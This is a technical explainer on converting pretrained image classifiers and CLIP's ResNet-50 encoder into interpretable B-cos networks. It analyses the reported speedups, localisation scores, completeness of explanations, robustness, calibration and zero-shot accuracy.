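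Someone who wants an ImageNet classifier with B-cos explanations may not need to train anything. Böhle and colleagues published all their trained models, and their software package can load pretrained B-cos models. Conversion makes more sense when the source model offers something those models lack, such as training on private images or useful features learned from unlabelled data. It is also the better way to get a small B-cos transformer, because those trained from scratch are much less accurate.

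### Did the two papers use the same test images?

In the published comparison, the from-scratch models were probably tested on whole resized images and the converted models on central 224-pixel squares.

A typical 4:3 photograph measures about 341 by 256 pixels after resizing. A central 224-pixel square contains only 57% of those pixels, so an object near the edge can be partly or entirely missing. Using whole images may therefore give the from-scratch models a small advantage, in which case conversion gains slightly more than the published figures suggest.

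The effect seems small for the one network with two available measurements. In their experiments on individual design choices, Arya and colleagues list the from-scratch ResNet-18 at 68.5%, 0.2 pp below the published figure. They also list the original ResNet-18 at 69.6%, 0.2 pp below torchvision's figure. Because torchvision also uses 224-pixel central squares, some other detail of image preparation may explain the difference.

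A discrepancy of this size cannot explain a median gain of 1.5 pp, but it matters for the ViT_C-Base, where the converted model is only 0.4 pp behind, and for the ResNet-50 V1, where the converted model is 0.7 pp ahead. It could matter more for the 600-epoch ResNet-50, which trained on 176-pixel images and may have benefited more from larger test images. Part of its 2.2 pp lead may come from the test procedure, so if the choice between the two models is close, it would be worth testing both on the same images.

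### What the 5.2-fold speedup measures

Arya and colleagues report that conversion is on average 5.2 times as fast as training a B-cos network from scratch. For each architecture, they divided the 90 epochs of from-scratch training by the number of epochs the converted model needed to match the from-scratch model's final accuracy. The DenseNet-121 needed 19 epochs, a speedup of 4.7.

| Model | From-scratch accuracy to match | Epochs needed | Speedup | Converted model after 90 epochs |
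|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 60.0% | 10 | 9.0 | 69.3% |
| ViT_C-Tiny | 67.3% | 10 | 9.0 | 72.3% |
| ViT-Small | 69.2% | 10 | 9.0 | 75.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.6% | 19 | 4.7 | 76.3% |
| ViT_C-Small | 74.5% | 32 | 2.8 | 76.0% |
| ViT-Base | 74.4% | 57 | 1.6 | 75.3% |
| ViT_C-Base | 77.1% | never | none | 76.7% |

The largest speedups occur where the from-scratch model is least accurate. The converted ViT-Tiny reaches 60.0% nine times as fast, but few people would want a classifier that is 10 pp less accurate than the standard one. The accuracies in this section's first table required all 90 epochs, so reaching them saves no training time.

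The average also leaves out the two models that never caught up, ViT_C-Base and one of the Large transformers. Counting each of them as a speedup of 1, which is still generous, would reduce the average from 5.2 to 4.5.

Averaging the ratios further overstates the computing time saved, because the largest speedups dominate the average. The six models in the table that caught up have an average speedup of 6.0, but together they needed 138 epochs instead of 540, a 3.9-fold saving. Even this comparison counts an epoch of ViT-Tiny the same as an epoch of ViT-Base, which takes far more computing and had the smallest speedup.

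The calculation also leaves out pretraining. The ViT-Small needs 90 epochs as a standard model and 10 more as a B-cos model, for a total of 100, compared with 90 for training from scratch. Leaving out pretraining is reasonable for weights that anyone can download, but it would be misleading if a hospital, for example, had to train its own standard classifier just to convert it.

A short conversion may nevertheless achieve more than the speedup suggests. At epoch 10 of a 90-epoch cosine schedule, the learning rate is still 97% of its starting value, and networks usually gain accuracy as it falls. A run of 10 or 20 epochs whose learning rate falls to zero by the end would probably give a better model than the 90-epoch run does at the same epoch. If computing time is limited, a short run is worth trying before the full 90 epochs.

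### The cost of each training step

The speedup compares two B-cos networks, so it leaves out the extra time a B-cos network takes per image than a standard one. The only published figure for this overhead among these experiments is from Böhle and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that it was up to 60% for both training and inference. At 60%, a 90-epoch conversion would take as long as 144 epochs of standard training. If a standard epoch takes 20 minutes, that is 48 hours, compared with 30 hours for fine-tuning the standard network for 90 epochs.

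Böhle and colleagues attributed the overhead to scaling the weight vectors and computing the cosine factor. These steps add few calculations. In a 3×3 convolution with 256 input and 256 output channels, the ordinary weighted sums need about 590,000 multiplications per image location. Computing the length of the input patch, which all 256 units share, and performing a few extra operations per output takes somewhat over a thousand calculations, or about 0.2% of the total.

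A 60% slowdown therefore probably comes from moving data. After the convolution, the program reads and writes all the outputs several more times to divide, take absolute values and multiply. Standard networks run on code that hardware makers have optimised for years, often by combining such steps into one.

A converted model should also have less overhead than the 2022 networks, because it does not scale its weight vectors. Böhle and colleagues describe the models in their newer software as more efficient and easier to train than the original ones, but they give no figure. The 60% is best treated as a cautious upper estimate. Timing a few hundred training steps of the standard and converted networks on the machine that will be used for training takes minutes and gives a much better estimate.

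The same overhead applies to every prediction, but for most users this extra time adds up to less than the training time. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so a 90-epoch run processes about 115 million. Training on an image takes roughly as long as three predictions, so the whole run takes as long as about 350 million predictions. With a 60% overhead, the extra prediction time would exceed the conversion time only after about 900 million images.

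### Architectures beyond the twelve

The twelve conversions cover two ResNets, a DenseNet and plain vision transformers with and without a convolutional stem. They do not include ConvNeXt, which lost 4.4 to 5.0 pp in the from-scratch experiments. Conversion avoided a similar or larger loss in the small transformers, so it might also help ConvNeXt, but ConvNeXt has fewer normalisation layers to keep the signal stable after B rises to 2.

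In language models, *B-cos LM* replaces all linear transformations with B-cos versions that start from the original weights, whereas the vision transformers trained from scratch kept the query, key and value projections linear. This suggests that conversion can work when these projections are also changed, though results from language models are weak evidence of how accurate a converted image classifier would be.

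For a newer image model, a pilot run is a better guide than the averages from these twelve models. The run should fine-tune both the converted network and an unchanged copy of the source model for the same 10 or 20 epochs, then test them on the same images. If the unchanged copy also loses accuracy, as the ResNet-50 V2 did, the fine-tuning recipe should be adjusted before the B-cos settings.

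## Checking what conversion preserves besides accuracy

Converted classifiers localise objects about as well as B-cos models trained from scratch, and far better than the standard models they came from. But fine-tuning changes the network, so the explanations describe the converted model, not the original. The two models may still make different predictions even if their accuracy is similar. B-cos ResNets and DenseNets trained from scratch do very badly on corrupted images, so conversion may also weaken the network in ways that accuracy and localisation don't measure.

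### Localisation across architectures

Arya and colleagues ran the grid pointing game (GridPG) on their converted classifiers. The localisation scores were 32.7 to 71.0 percentage points higher than those of the standard models. The convolutional networks scored as follows, with one run per conversion:

| Model | Standard | From-scratch B-cos | Converted | Gain over standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
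| ResNet-18 | 21.2% | 88.0% | 87.4% | +66.2 pp |
| ResNet-50, V1 weights | 24.8% | 90.4% | 92.4% | +67.6 pp |
| ResNet-50, V2 weights | 24.2% | 90.4% | 91.7% | +67.5 pp |
| DenseNet-121 | 20.2% | 92.3% | 91.2% | +71.0 pp |

The converted models range from 1.1 pp below the from-scratch ones to 2.0 pp above them. Neither kind is consistently higher, so the two are about equal.

Since all four convolutional networks gained at least 66 pp, the smallest gain of 32.7 pp must belong to a transformer. Transformers have less room to improve because an evenly spread map already scores 25% on their 2×2 grids, compared with 11% on the 3×3 grids used for convolutional networks. The final score also depends on the starting score. A model that gained 32.7 pp would reach about 58% if it started at 25%, but about 93% if it started at 60%. Arya and colleagues consider the converted models on par with B-cos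 models trained from scratch across architectures.

Conversion creates good localisation, which the standard models lack. This depends little on the pretrained weights. When Arya and colleagues applied the conversion recipe to a ResNet-50 with random weights, it scored 88.8% on localisation, compared with 90.9% when starting from DINO weights and 91.2% from CLIP weights. Pretraining therefore adds about 2 pp to the score, and the B-cos layers and their training account for most of the rest.

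After a single epoch of fine-tuning, the visual explanations in examples from Arya and colleagues already resembled those of B-cos models. Arya and colleagues suggest that conventional models may be closer to interpretable ones than researchers had thought. The speed of the change fits that view, but the network that started from random weights reached nearly the same score without any conventional training.

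### What a high GridPG score leaves open

GridPG measures the share of positive contributions that fall in the correct cell of the grid, whether or not they fall on the object. If that cell shows a dog on grass and 95% of the positive contributions fall on the grass, the map scores at least 95%. A network that recognises dogs by the grass around them could therefore score very well.

B-cos models seem to rely on backgrounds slightly more than standard models do. Hesse and colleagues compared twelve B-cos models trained from scratch with standard ones, using an existing set of images in which objects had been cut out of their original scenes and placed on backgrounds from either their own class or a random class. The B-cos models were about 10 pp less accurate on random backgrounds than on matching ones, and the standard models about 7 pp (p < 0.05).

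GridPG is also limited by its easy test images, because people often want an explanation when a prediction looks wrong or doubtful. A grid of nine unrelated photographs differs from almost any image the network will receive in use. If testers choose the most confident images separately for each network, a source model and its converted version may not be tested on the same grids. A high score also doesn't show that an explanation is complete, since the converted ResNet-50 V1 localised equally well with and without its biases.

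Someone converting a model for a particular task could supplement GridPG with images where people have outlined the object. The share of positive contributions inside the outline would show how much the model relies on the background. The test set should include misclassified images, with separate maps for the predicted class and the correct one.

### Comparison with GradCAM and other post-hoc methods

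Post-hoc methods explain a trained network without changing it, so they are the main alternative to conversion. Arya and colleagues applied six of them to the standard ResNet-50 V1 and DenseNet-121:

- Gradient measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the logit.
- Input × Gradient multiplies that gradient by the pixel's value.
- Guided Backpropagation changes the gradient calculation so that only positive signals pass backwards through each ReLU.
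- Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a reference image, often a black one, to the real image.
- DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image.
- GradCAM combines the feature maps of a late layer, weighted by their importance for the class, into a coarse heat map.

The linear summaries of the two converted models had higher localisation scores than all six methods. Input × Gradient should score no better than the standard models did in the table above, because in a ReLU network it is the same calculation as the linear summary.

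This comparison changes both the network and the explanation method. Applying GradCAM and Integrated Gradients to the converted models too would show how much of the advantage comes from W(x) and how much from a network that is easier to explain. The results are still useful for choosing between conversion and a post-hoc method, although they cover no transformers and rely on GridPG alone. A post-hoc method also needs no retraining and explains the network already in use, advantages that a localisation score doesn't measure.

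Like B-cos explanations, Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, even for a standard model with biases. Its contributions add up to the difference between the network's output on the real image and its output on a reference image. However, they depend on the choice of reference and on gradients at images between the two, whereas W(x) depends only on the real image.

Researchers have also tested explanations by deleting part of an image and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Deletion can produce images unlike any in the training data, so the change in output is hard to interpret. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) introduces a single-deletion score designed to avoid this problem and to allow comparisons between models. It ranks 23 attribution methods and finds that intrinsically explainable models beat standard ones by a large margin.

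That supports building explanations into the network, as B-cos does, but the result covers a broad group of models and includes no score for converted ones. The same study found that Integrated Gradients can outperform GradCAM-like methods and that models with better attributions tend to be less accurate. A post-hoc method that scores lower than a converted model on GridPG may therefore do better on a test of correctness, so a comparison of the two should include both kinds of test.

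### Completeness after conversion

In a converted convolutional network, the contributions add up to each logit, apart from the fixed constant shared by all classes. However, they refer to normalised pixel values. With the average of 0.485 and standard deviation of 0.229 used earlier, a red value of 0.6 becomes 0.502, and an effective weight of 2 gives a contribution of 1.00. Written in terms of the original pixel value, the same contribution is

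2 × 0.6 / 0.229 − 2 × 0.485 / 0.229 = 5.24 − 4.24 = 1.00

The 4.24 comes from the training average, much like the stored averages that B-cos batch normalisation leaves out. A converted model's map therefore explains how the image differs from a uniform image of average colour. B-cos models trained from scratch don't normalise their inputs, so a plain grey area may contribute to their maps but not to a converted model's.

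Converted transformers have a larger gap in completeness, because the position codes p remain outside W(x). For a given image, the output is

y(x) = W(x)x + P(x)p

where P(x) is the matrix that the later layers apply to the position codes, again leaving out the fixed constant. If a token contains 3 from the image and 1 from its position code, and the later layers multiply it by 0.5, the output is 2. The image contributes 1.5 of this and the position code 0.5, which the explanation omits.

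Arya and colleagues do not report the size of this remainder for their converted transformers, but users can calculate it as y(x) − W(x)x. The useful quantity is how much the remainder contributes to the gap between the two highest-scoring classes. If the predicted class leads by 3 and the remainder accounts for 2 of that, the picture explains only a third of the lead. Position can matter even when the remainder is small, because the position codes also influence the attention weights and therefore W(x).

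### The converted model is not the source model

Before fine-tuning, the rewritten network's W(x) still describes the source model, but it leaves out the biases and localises poorly. Raising B, removing the biases and fine-tuning make W(x) readable as a picture, but it then describes a different network.

Suppose a hospital worries that its classifier recognises a disease by a scanner's markings. It converts the classifier, and the new explanations highlight only the lungs. This is evidence that the converted model doesn't rely on the markings, but the original may still do so, because fine-tuning could have changed which features the network uses. The hospital would have to replace the original with the converted model to benefit from the explanations.

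Accuracy gives only loose limits on how much conversion changes a model's predictions. The ResNet-50 V2 lost 3.6 pp in conversion, so its predictions must differ from the source's on at least 3.6% of the test images, or 1,800 of ImageNet's 50,000. The ViT-Base has 75.3% accuracy before and after conversion, so its two versions could agree on every image. They could also disagree on as many as 49.4% of the images, if each version were right on all of the 24.7% that the other got wrong. The true figure is probably much lower, since the converted model started from the source's weights.

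Arya and colleagues do not report how often their source and converted classifiers agree, or how similar the two classifiers' internal features are. Agreement and feature similarity have to be measured separately, because two networks can both label an image "ship" even if one responds to the hull and the other to the water.

Running each model once over the test images is enough to measure how well their predictions agree. The most useful results would be the share of images with the same predicted class, the share of the source model's errors that the converted model repeats, and the correlation between their logits. To compare internal features, researchers often use centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two networks' layers group the same images.

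Measuring how often a converted model agrees with its source requires a baseline, because further training changes predictions even without B-cos layers. The baseline could be a copy of the source model fine-tuned for the same 90 epochs. If that copy agreed with the source on 90% of images and the converted model agreed on 85%, the B-cos changes would probably account for only part of the converted model's 15% disagreement.

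The converted classifiers train on ImageNet's labels, so their training doesn't directly reward agreement with the source model. When the source misclassifies a training image, the loss pushes the converted model away from the source's answer. For CLIP, Arya and colleagues instead trained the converted model to match the source's outputs. The same approach might keep a classifier closer to its source, but even if the two models matched closely on test images, an explanation of one would not be an explanation of the other.

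### Robustness and calibration

The largest outside test of B-cos models, by Hesse and colleagues, used twelve models that Böhle and colleagues trained from scratch and no converted ones. The study isn't fully independent, because Schiele co-wrote both it and the B-cos papers, but its results are largely unfavourable to B-cos. It leaves out the quality of explanations, which the researchers considered hard to compare across models that need different explanation methods.

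The individual results show that the B-cos models' poor average on corrupted images combines two very different groups:

| Architecture | Accuracy kept on corrupted images, standard | Accuracy kept, B-cos | Calibration error, standard | Calibration error, B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 47% | 11% | 0.0018 | 0.0190 |
| ResNet-34 | 52% | 15% | 0.0020 | 0.0121 |
| ResNet-50 | 51% | 14% | 0.0021 | 0.0208 |
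| ResNet-101 | 57% | 17% | 0.0023 | 0.0042 |
| DenseNet-121 | 54% | 17% | 0.0017 | 0.0099 |
| ViT-Base | 66% | 66% | 0.0034 | 0.0042 |

On corrupted images, the nine B-cos ResNets and DenseNets in the study kept only 11% to 18% of their accuracy. The B-cos ResNet-50 had about 11% accuracy on these images, compared with about 39% for the standard ResNet-50. The B-cos ViT-Base kept the same share of its accuracy as the standard ViT-Base, and the two B-cos ConvNeXts kept 52% and 57%.

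B-cos layers alone therefore don't explain the collapse. Neither does the class-by-class loss, since the ConvNeXts also trained with it. One possible cause is the batch normalisation in ResNets and DenseNets, whose stored statistics may be a poor fit for a blurred or low-contrast image, whereas the usual normalisation in transformers and ConvNeXts can adapt to the current image. Augmentation may also contribute, because the B-cos ConvNeXts trained with much heavier augmentation than the ResNets and DenseNets.

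Converted ResNets and DenseNets share several features with the fragile group, including batch normalisation and training with only random crops and flips. But they start from weights that are much more robust to corrupted images, and some of that robustness may survive conversion. Running the published converted models on ImageNet-C, the set of corrupted ImageNet images that Hesse and colleagues used, would settle this without any new training. Until then, anyone who expects blurred, noisy or heavily compressed images should test a converted ResNet or DenseNet on such images before deploying it.

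The calibration error in the table measures the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It combines two standard measures on a scale that is hard to interpret by itself, so the ratios between models are more informative. The B-cos ResNet-50's error is about ten times the standard model's, while the B-cos ResNet-101's is less than twice as high. Because the ratios vary this much within one family, it is hard to predict how well a converted model will be calibrated.

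Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor robustness. A common remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one constant chosen on held-out images. This doesn't change the predicted class, and dividing W(x) by the same constant keeps the explanation complete.

Hesse and colleagues also tested adversarial attacks, which make small, deliberate changes to an image to cause an error. Each step of their attacks could change a pixel by about 3% of its range. The B-cos models kept 2% of their accuracy and the standard models kept 7%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, the B-cos models kept about 0% and the standard models about 3%. The standard models have so little robustness to these attacks that conversion can't reduce it much, except perhaps in transformers. The standard ViT-Base kept 18% of its accuracy under the weaker attacks, and its B-cos version kept only 1%.

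The fairness measure is how evenly accuracy and confidence are spread across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with 1 being perfectly even. The B-cos models scored 0.75 and the standard models 0.77, a difference that is not statistically significant at the 5% level. This measure doesn't compare groups of people, so a converted model that makes decisions about people needs a separate test on each group.

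## Converting CLIP and testing its zero-shot accuracy

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption produce similar outputs. Arya and colleagues converted the image encoder of one CLIP model into a B-cos network and left the text encoder unchanged. The best converted version keeps about 98% of the original's accuracy on ImageNet, but only about two thirds on car models and handwritten digits, and it can barely recognize house numbers.

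### How CLIP classifies images

Each encoder turns its input into a vector called an embedding. CLIP's training raises the cosine similarity between the embeddings of matching images and texts and lowers it for mismatched ones. To classify an image, a user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose text embedding is most similar to the image embedding. The accuracy of this method is called zero-shot accuracy because the model needs no training on labelled examples of those classes.

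CLIP is harder to convert than a classifier because its converted encoder has to embed every kind of image correctly relative to any text a user might write, whereas a converted ImageNet classifier only has to get 1,000 outputs right on photographs like those it trained on.

Arya and colleagues converted the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, describes several changes from an ordinary ResNet-50. The network blurs its feature maps before shrinking them, which may make a converted version less prone to the grid patterns that strided convolutions cause. It also replaces the final averaging over image locations with attention pooling, a single attention layer whose query comes from the average of all locations, and this change affects the explanations.

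### Training the converted encoder to match the original

Arya and colleagues rewrote the encoder as they had the classifiers, then fine-tuned it to reproduce the original encoder's embeddings. They used the SigLIP loss, which *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced for matching images with captions, replacing the caption embeddings with the original encoder's image embeddings.

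For a batch of n images, let x_i be the converted model's embedding of image i and y_j the original model's embedding of image j, both scaled to length one. The loss is

L = −(1/n) Σ_i Σ_j log σ(z_ij · (t · x_iᵀy_j + b))

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns a number into a probability. The label z_ij is 1 if both embeddings come from the same image and −1 if they don't. The numbers t and b set the scale and the threshold, and Zhai and colleagues start them at 10 and −10 and let training adjust them. (Their printed formula gives b the opposite sign, but their pseudocode matches the version here. With the opposite sign, a start of −10 would make the model treat nearly every pair as a match.)

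If the two embeddings of one image have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the bracket at the starting values equals 10 × 0.9 − 10 = −1, the probability of a match is 27%, and the pair adds 1.31 to the sum. For embeddings of two different images with a similarity of 0.7, the bracket equals −3 and the pair adds only 0.05. Training therefore pulls the converted embedding strongly towards its own target and pushes it weakly away from the others.

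If two photographs show nearly identical cars, their original embeddings are close together, and an exact copy of the original model would keep them close. The loss instead pushes the converted embedding of one photograph away from the original embedding of the other. This could sharpen the distinction between similar images or distort it. Training a second version with a loss that only pulls matching embeddings together would show which.

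The loss compares only image embeddings, so it needs neither class labels nor captions. It also suits training with limited compute, since Zhai and colleagues found that in image-text training it clearly beat the more common softmax loss at batch sizes below about 16,000.

The usual explanation of why B-cos weights align with the image doesn't directly apply to CLIP. Training a classifier favors alignment because the loss falls when the correct logit grows. CLIP's embeddings have length one, so larger outputs don't lower the loss. Training presumably favors alignment indirectly, because some units have to respond more strongly than others to point an embedding in the right direction, and at B=2 a unit responds more strongly when its weights align with the input.

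### Training data and computing time

Arya and colleagues trained one version of the converted CLIP on ImageNet's photographs and another on CC3M, a set of about three million captioned web images. CC3M's images are more varied than ImageNet's. The loss doesn't use the captions.

The paper describes the training time inconsistently. It gives 30 epochs for CC3M in one place and 28 days of GPU time for 90 epochs in another. If the 28 days refer to CC3M, 30 epochs would take a little over nine days. If the 90 epochs refer to ImageNet, the ImageNet and CC3M versions were trained on similar numbers of images, about 115 million and 90 million, counting repeats. For a similar conversion, it would be safer to time a few hundred steps before relying on either figure.

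Each step also takes longer than in ordinary fine-tuning, because the original encoder has to process the images too. The experiment names in Arya and colleagues' code indicate that training used random crops, and each crop needs its own target, so the original encoder's outputs can't be computed once and stored. If a training step takes as long as three predictions, running an original encoder of the same size adds about a third to the time.

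The conversion still takes far less training than CLIP itself, which was trained for 32 epochs on 400 million image-text pairs, or 12.8 billion pairs counting repeats. Even 90 epochs on CC3M come to about 2% of that.

### Zero-shot accuracy by type of image

The accuracies below are fractions, so 0.60 means 60%. "Kept" is the converted model's accuracy divided by the original's.

| Type of image | Dataset | Original CLIP | Converted on ImageNet | Kept | Converted on CC3M | Kept |
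|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | ImageNet | 0.60 | 0.59 | 98% | 0.52 | 87% |
| Car models | Cars | 0.54 | 0.37 | 69% | 0.35 | 65% |
| Traffic signs | GTSRB | 0.35 | 0.21 | 60% | 0.32 | 91% |
| House numbers | SVHN | 0.30 | 0.11 | 37% | 0.13 | 43% |
| Handwritten digits | MNIST | 0.58 | 0.38 | 66% | 0.38 | 66% |

Arya and colleagues describe the converted model's zero-shot performance as competitive across a variety of datasets. This is fair for ImageNet and, with CC3M training, for traffic signs, but hard to justify for cars and digits, where the model loses 17 to 20 percentage points.

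Random guessing would score 0.10 on the house-number dataset SVHN, which has ten classes. The ImageNet-trained version keeps only about 5% of the original's accuracy above chance, and the CC3M-trained version about 15%. Since the digit 1 makes up about a fifth of the test images, a program that always answered "1" would beat both. The original scores only 0.30, so few people would use this CLIP model to read house numbers anyway. The drop matters more as a warning that conversion can remove an ability almost completely while barely changing ImageNet accuracy.

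The 98% on ImageNet is also the least demanding result in the table. That version was trained, without labels, to copy the original's embeddings on ImageNet's training images, which include many examples of each class and closely resemble the test images. The version trained on CC3M had no such advantage and kept 87%, which is a better guide to how a converted encoder performs on everyday objects outside its training set.

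### Do the B-cos layers or the training images cause the losses?

For traffic signs, changing the training images from ImageNet to CC3M raised accuracy from 0.21 to 0.32. Both versions have the same B-cos layers, so the layers can't have caused the lower score. The near-perfect result on ImageNet also suggests that the layers aren't the problem, since a B-cos ResNet-50 can apparently reproduce CLIP's embeddings well on the kinds of images it trains on.

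The cause is less clear for cars and digits, because both versions do badly. Perhaps neither training set contains enough close-ups of digits, or enough different car models, for the encoder to relearn the details. Alternatively, B-cos units may miss the thin strokes and small badges that distinguish these images, because they respond weakly to faint details.

Continuing the conversion on unlabelled images of cars or house numbers would be a small experiment that could help separate these explanations. If accuracy recovered, the original training images were the problem, and anyone with unlabelled images from their own field could easily fix it. If it didn't, the layers would be the more likely cause.

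Fine-tuning a standard copy with the same recipe is a good control for classifiers, but it is less useful for CLIP because an unmodified copy already produces the target embeddings before any training. A better control would be a standard encoder impaired to a comparable degree, for example by removing its biases while keeping B at 1. If the same training restored its accuracy on ImageNet but not on cars, the B-cos layers would not be the cause of the low accuracy on cars.

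Arya and colleagues' code automatically measures zero-shot accuracy at the start of every training epoch, but it uses text embeddings for ImageNet's classes. Someone who watches only that number could finish a long run without noticing the drop in accuracy on other images. Also testing on one or two small datasets close to the intended use would reveal it early.

### Linear probing

Zero-shot accuracy depends on whether the image embedding contains the relevant information and whether it lies in the right direction relative to the text embeddings. Linear probing tests only whether the information is there, because it trains a linear classifier on the frozen image encoder's outputs, using labelled images and no text encoder.

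Most of the losses are smaller under linear probing. Accuracy on Cars falls from 0.80 to 0.71, so the converted encoder keeps 89% of the original's accuracy, compared with 69% or less in the zero-shot test. The converted encoder evidently still captures much of the information that distinguishes car models, but this information no longer matches the text embeddings.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the text embeddings for car models A and B point at 0° and 40°, and the original image embeddings of these cars point at 5° and 35°. Each image embedding is closest to the correct text embedding. If conversion rotates both image embeddings by 20°, to 25° and 55°, then both are closest to the text embedding for B, so every A is misclassified as B. A linear classifier trained on the new image embeddings can still separate them, with a boundary at 40°.

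Rendered text is an exception, because a linear classifier can't recover what the converted encoder has lost. The task is to decide whether a film review, drawn as an image, is positive or negative. Linear-probe accuracy falls from 0.72 to 0.56. Guessing would give about 0.50, so the converted encoder keeps only about a quarter of the original's advantage over guessing. CLIP learned to read from web images containing text, and fine-tuning on a much smaller set of images may have removed that ability. The weakness of B-cos units on fine detail could also contribute.

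When labels are available, these results favour training a linear classifier on the converted encoder over comparing images with text. W(x) can then explain the classifier's logits, though the classifier should have no bias term, so that the explanation stays complete. On Cars, the probe on the converted encoder has an accuracy of 0.71, against 0.54 for the original CLIP's zero-shot prediction, but it needs labelled cars and can recognise only the car models in its training set.

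### Text2Concept, a cheaper way to reach CLIP's text space

Text2Concept connects an image encoder to CLIP's text encoder without retraining either one. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, pass the same images through the frozen encoder f and through CLIP's image encoder. They then fit a matrix A and a constant vector c that minimise the average of

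‖A f(x) + c − CLIP(x)‖²

over ImageNet's training images. This is ordinary linear regression. Once it is done, the mapped features can be compared with any text embedding, and the frozen encoder becomes a zero-shot classifier. They restricted the map to this simple form so that it couldn't add much meaning of its own.

Arya and colleagues include Text2Concept as a baseline in their CLIP evaluation. This is a sensible comparison because a B-cos classifier with a linear layer on top would also offer explanations for text, and would take far less computing than fine-tuning an entire encoder. There would be little reason to do the full conversion unless it clearly beat this baseline.

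Moayeri and colleagues report strong scores with standard encoders. The models they tested had about 25 million parameters and were trained only on ImageNet, yet they were often competitive with a CLIP model of about 80 million parameters and did better on a few tasks, notably recognising colours. On a small set of images with labelled attributes, similarity to the attribute's text predicted with an AUROC of 0.8 whether an image had the attribute. A linear classifier given only such similarities reached 93.8% accuracy.

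Those results don't transfer directly to the conversion experiments. Some of the tests used coarse groups of ImageNet classes, such as insects and carnivores, which are much easier to tell apart than car models. The target was also a different CLIP model, with a vision transformer as its image encoder. Classifying ImageNet rarely requires distinguishing two saloon cars, and the linear map A can't add that information because it can only rearrange what the frozen encoder already outputs. Conversion starts from an encoder that could distinguish such cars before it was converted.

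The constant c also breaks completeness for a B-cos encoder, because the similarity to a text with embedding t includes the term tᵀc, which doesn't come from the image. If c = (0.1, 0.2), this term adds 0.22 to the similarity for a text embedding of (0.6, 0.8) and 0.10 for one of (1, 0), before any scaling. Because the term differs between texts, it can change the predicted class, unlike the fixed constant that B-cos classifiers add to every logit. Fitting the map without c would avoid the problem but might reduce accuracy.

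The method is still used for standard models. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) fits the same kind of map to describe in words the features behind a classifier's decision.

### Locating objects named in text

A converted CLIP encoder can produce a contribution map for any text. Its embedding is W(x)x, so the similarity to a text with unit-length embedding t is

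tᵀW(x)x / ‖W(x)x‖

For a given image, the length in the denominator is a fixed number, so dividing the row vector tᵀW(x) by it gives each pixel's contribution to the similarity. Suppose one half of an image contributes (3, 0) to the embedding and the other half contributes (0, 4), so the embedding is (3, 4) and its length is 5. For the text (1, 0), the first half contributes 3/5 = 0.6 to the similarity and the second contributes 0. For the text (0.6, 0.8), the halves contribute 0.36 and 0.64.

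The text can be a class name, a colour or anything else the text encoder accepts. The example command in the released code runs the model to find green, blue and orange in a photograph. A classifier, by contrast, can produce maps only for its fixed list of classes.

Maps of the full embedding are diffuse in practice. Attention pooling sums the locations' value vectors with weights that depend only on the image, so the weights are the same whether the text mentions a dog or a sofa. The embedding has to summarise the whole scene, and many locations that have little to do with the text each add slightly to the similarity.

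To sharpen the maps, Arya and colleagues weight the value vectors by their cosine similarity to the text embedding. Imagine ten locations with value vectors of equal length and equal attention weights. The one that shows the dog has a cosine of 0.6 with "dog", and the nine others have 0.1 each:

| Weighting of the value vectors | Dog location | Nine other locations together | Share on the dog |
|---|---|---|---|
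| None | 0.6 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Cosine | 0.36 | 0.09 | 80% |
| Cosine squared | 0.216 | 0.009 | 96% |

The effect resembles that of raising B in a single layer. W(x) then traces the weighted sum back to the pixels.

However, the sharper map no longer explains the model's zero-shot prediction. The prediction uses the pooled embedding, in which the nine background locations supplied 60% of the similarity to "dog". After weighting, the contributions add up to a different quantity, which the user has created by choosing the text. A weighted map is good for finding where in the image something looks like a dog, but misleading as an explanation of why the model chose "dog". It will also highlight the most zebra-like patch in a picture without a zebra, so it makes sense to check the similarity score before trusting the map.

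For the second question, contrasting classes is likely to help more. If an image has a similarity of 0.25 to "dog" and 0.20 to "cat", most of what makes it similar to "dog" also makes it similar to "cat". Subtracting the "cat" map from the "dog" map leaves the contributions to the 0.05 difference that decided the prediction. This uses the unweighted embedding, so completeness holds, except for any part of the embedding that comes from the position codes in CLIP's attention pooling.

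For their localisation results, Arya and colleagues name the energy pointing game in the main text but the grid pointing game (GridPG) in an appendix. The energy pointing game measures the share of positive contributions that fall inside a box drawn around the object. An evenly spread map scores 50% on it if the box covers half the image, far more than it would on a grid, so these results shouldn't be compared with the GridPG scores of the converted classifiers.

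They used GradCAM to explain standard CLIP for comparison, but more specialised methods now exist. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) uses gradients to explain CLIP's image-text similarity without retraining, and it works with both ResNet and transformer encoders. It can also show which words in the text mattered, which the converted model can't do through W(x) because its text encoder is still an ordinary network. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) also works post hoc, splitting the output of CLIP's ResNet into contributions from individual neurons and attention heads. Both methods keep the original model and all of its zero-shot accuracy, a considerable advantage given the accuracy that conversion loses on cars and digits.

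### Later work on vision-language and self-supervised encoders

The converted ResNet-50 is still the only CLIP model in Arya and colleagues' code. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of b-cosification* lists downloadable weights for both its ImageNet and CC3M versions. Searches of the research literature up to October 2026 found no B-cos conversion of a larger CLIP model, a SigLIP encoder, or DINO as a general-purpose encoder. The earlier experiment with DINO weights used them only as a starting point for an ImageNet classifier.

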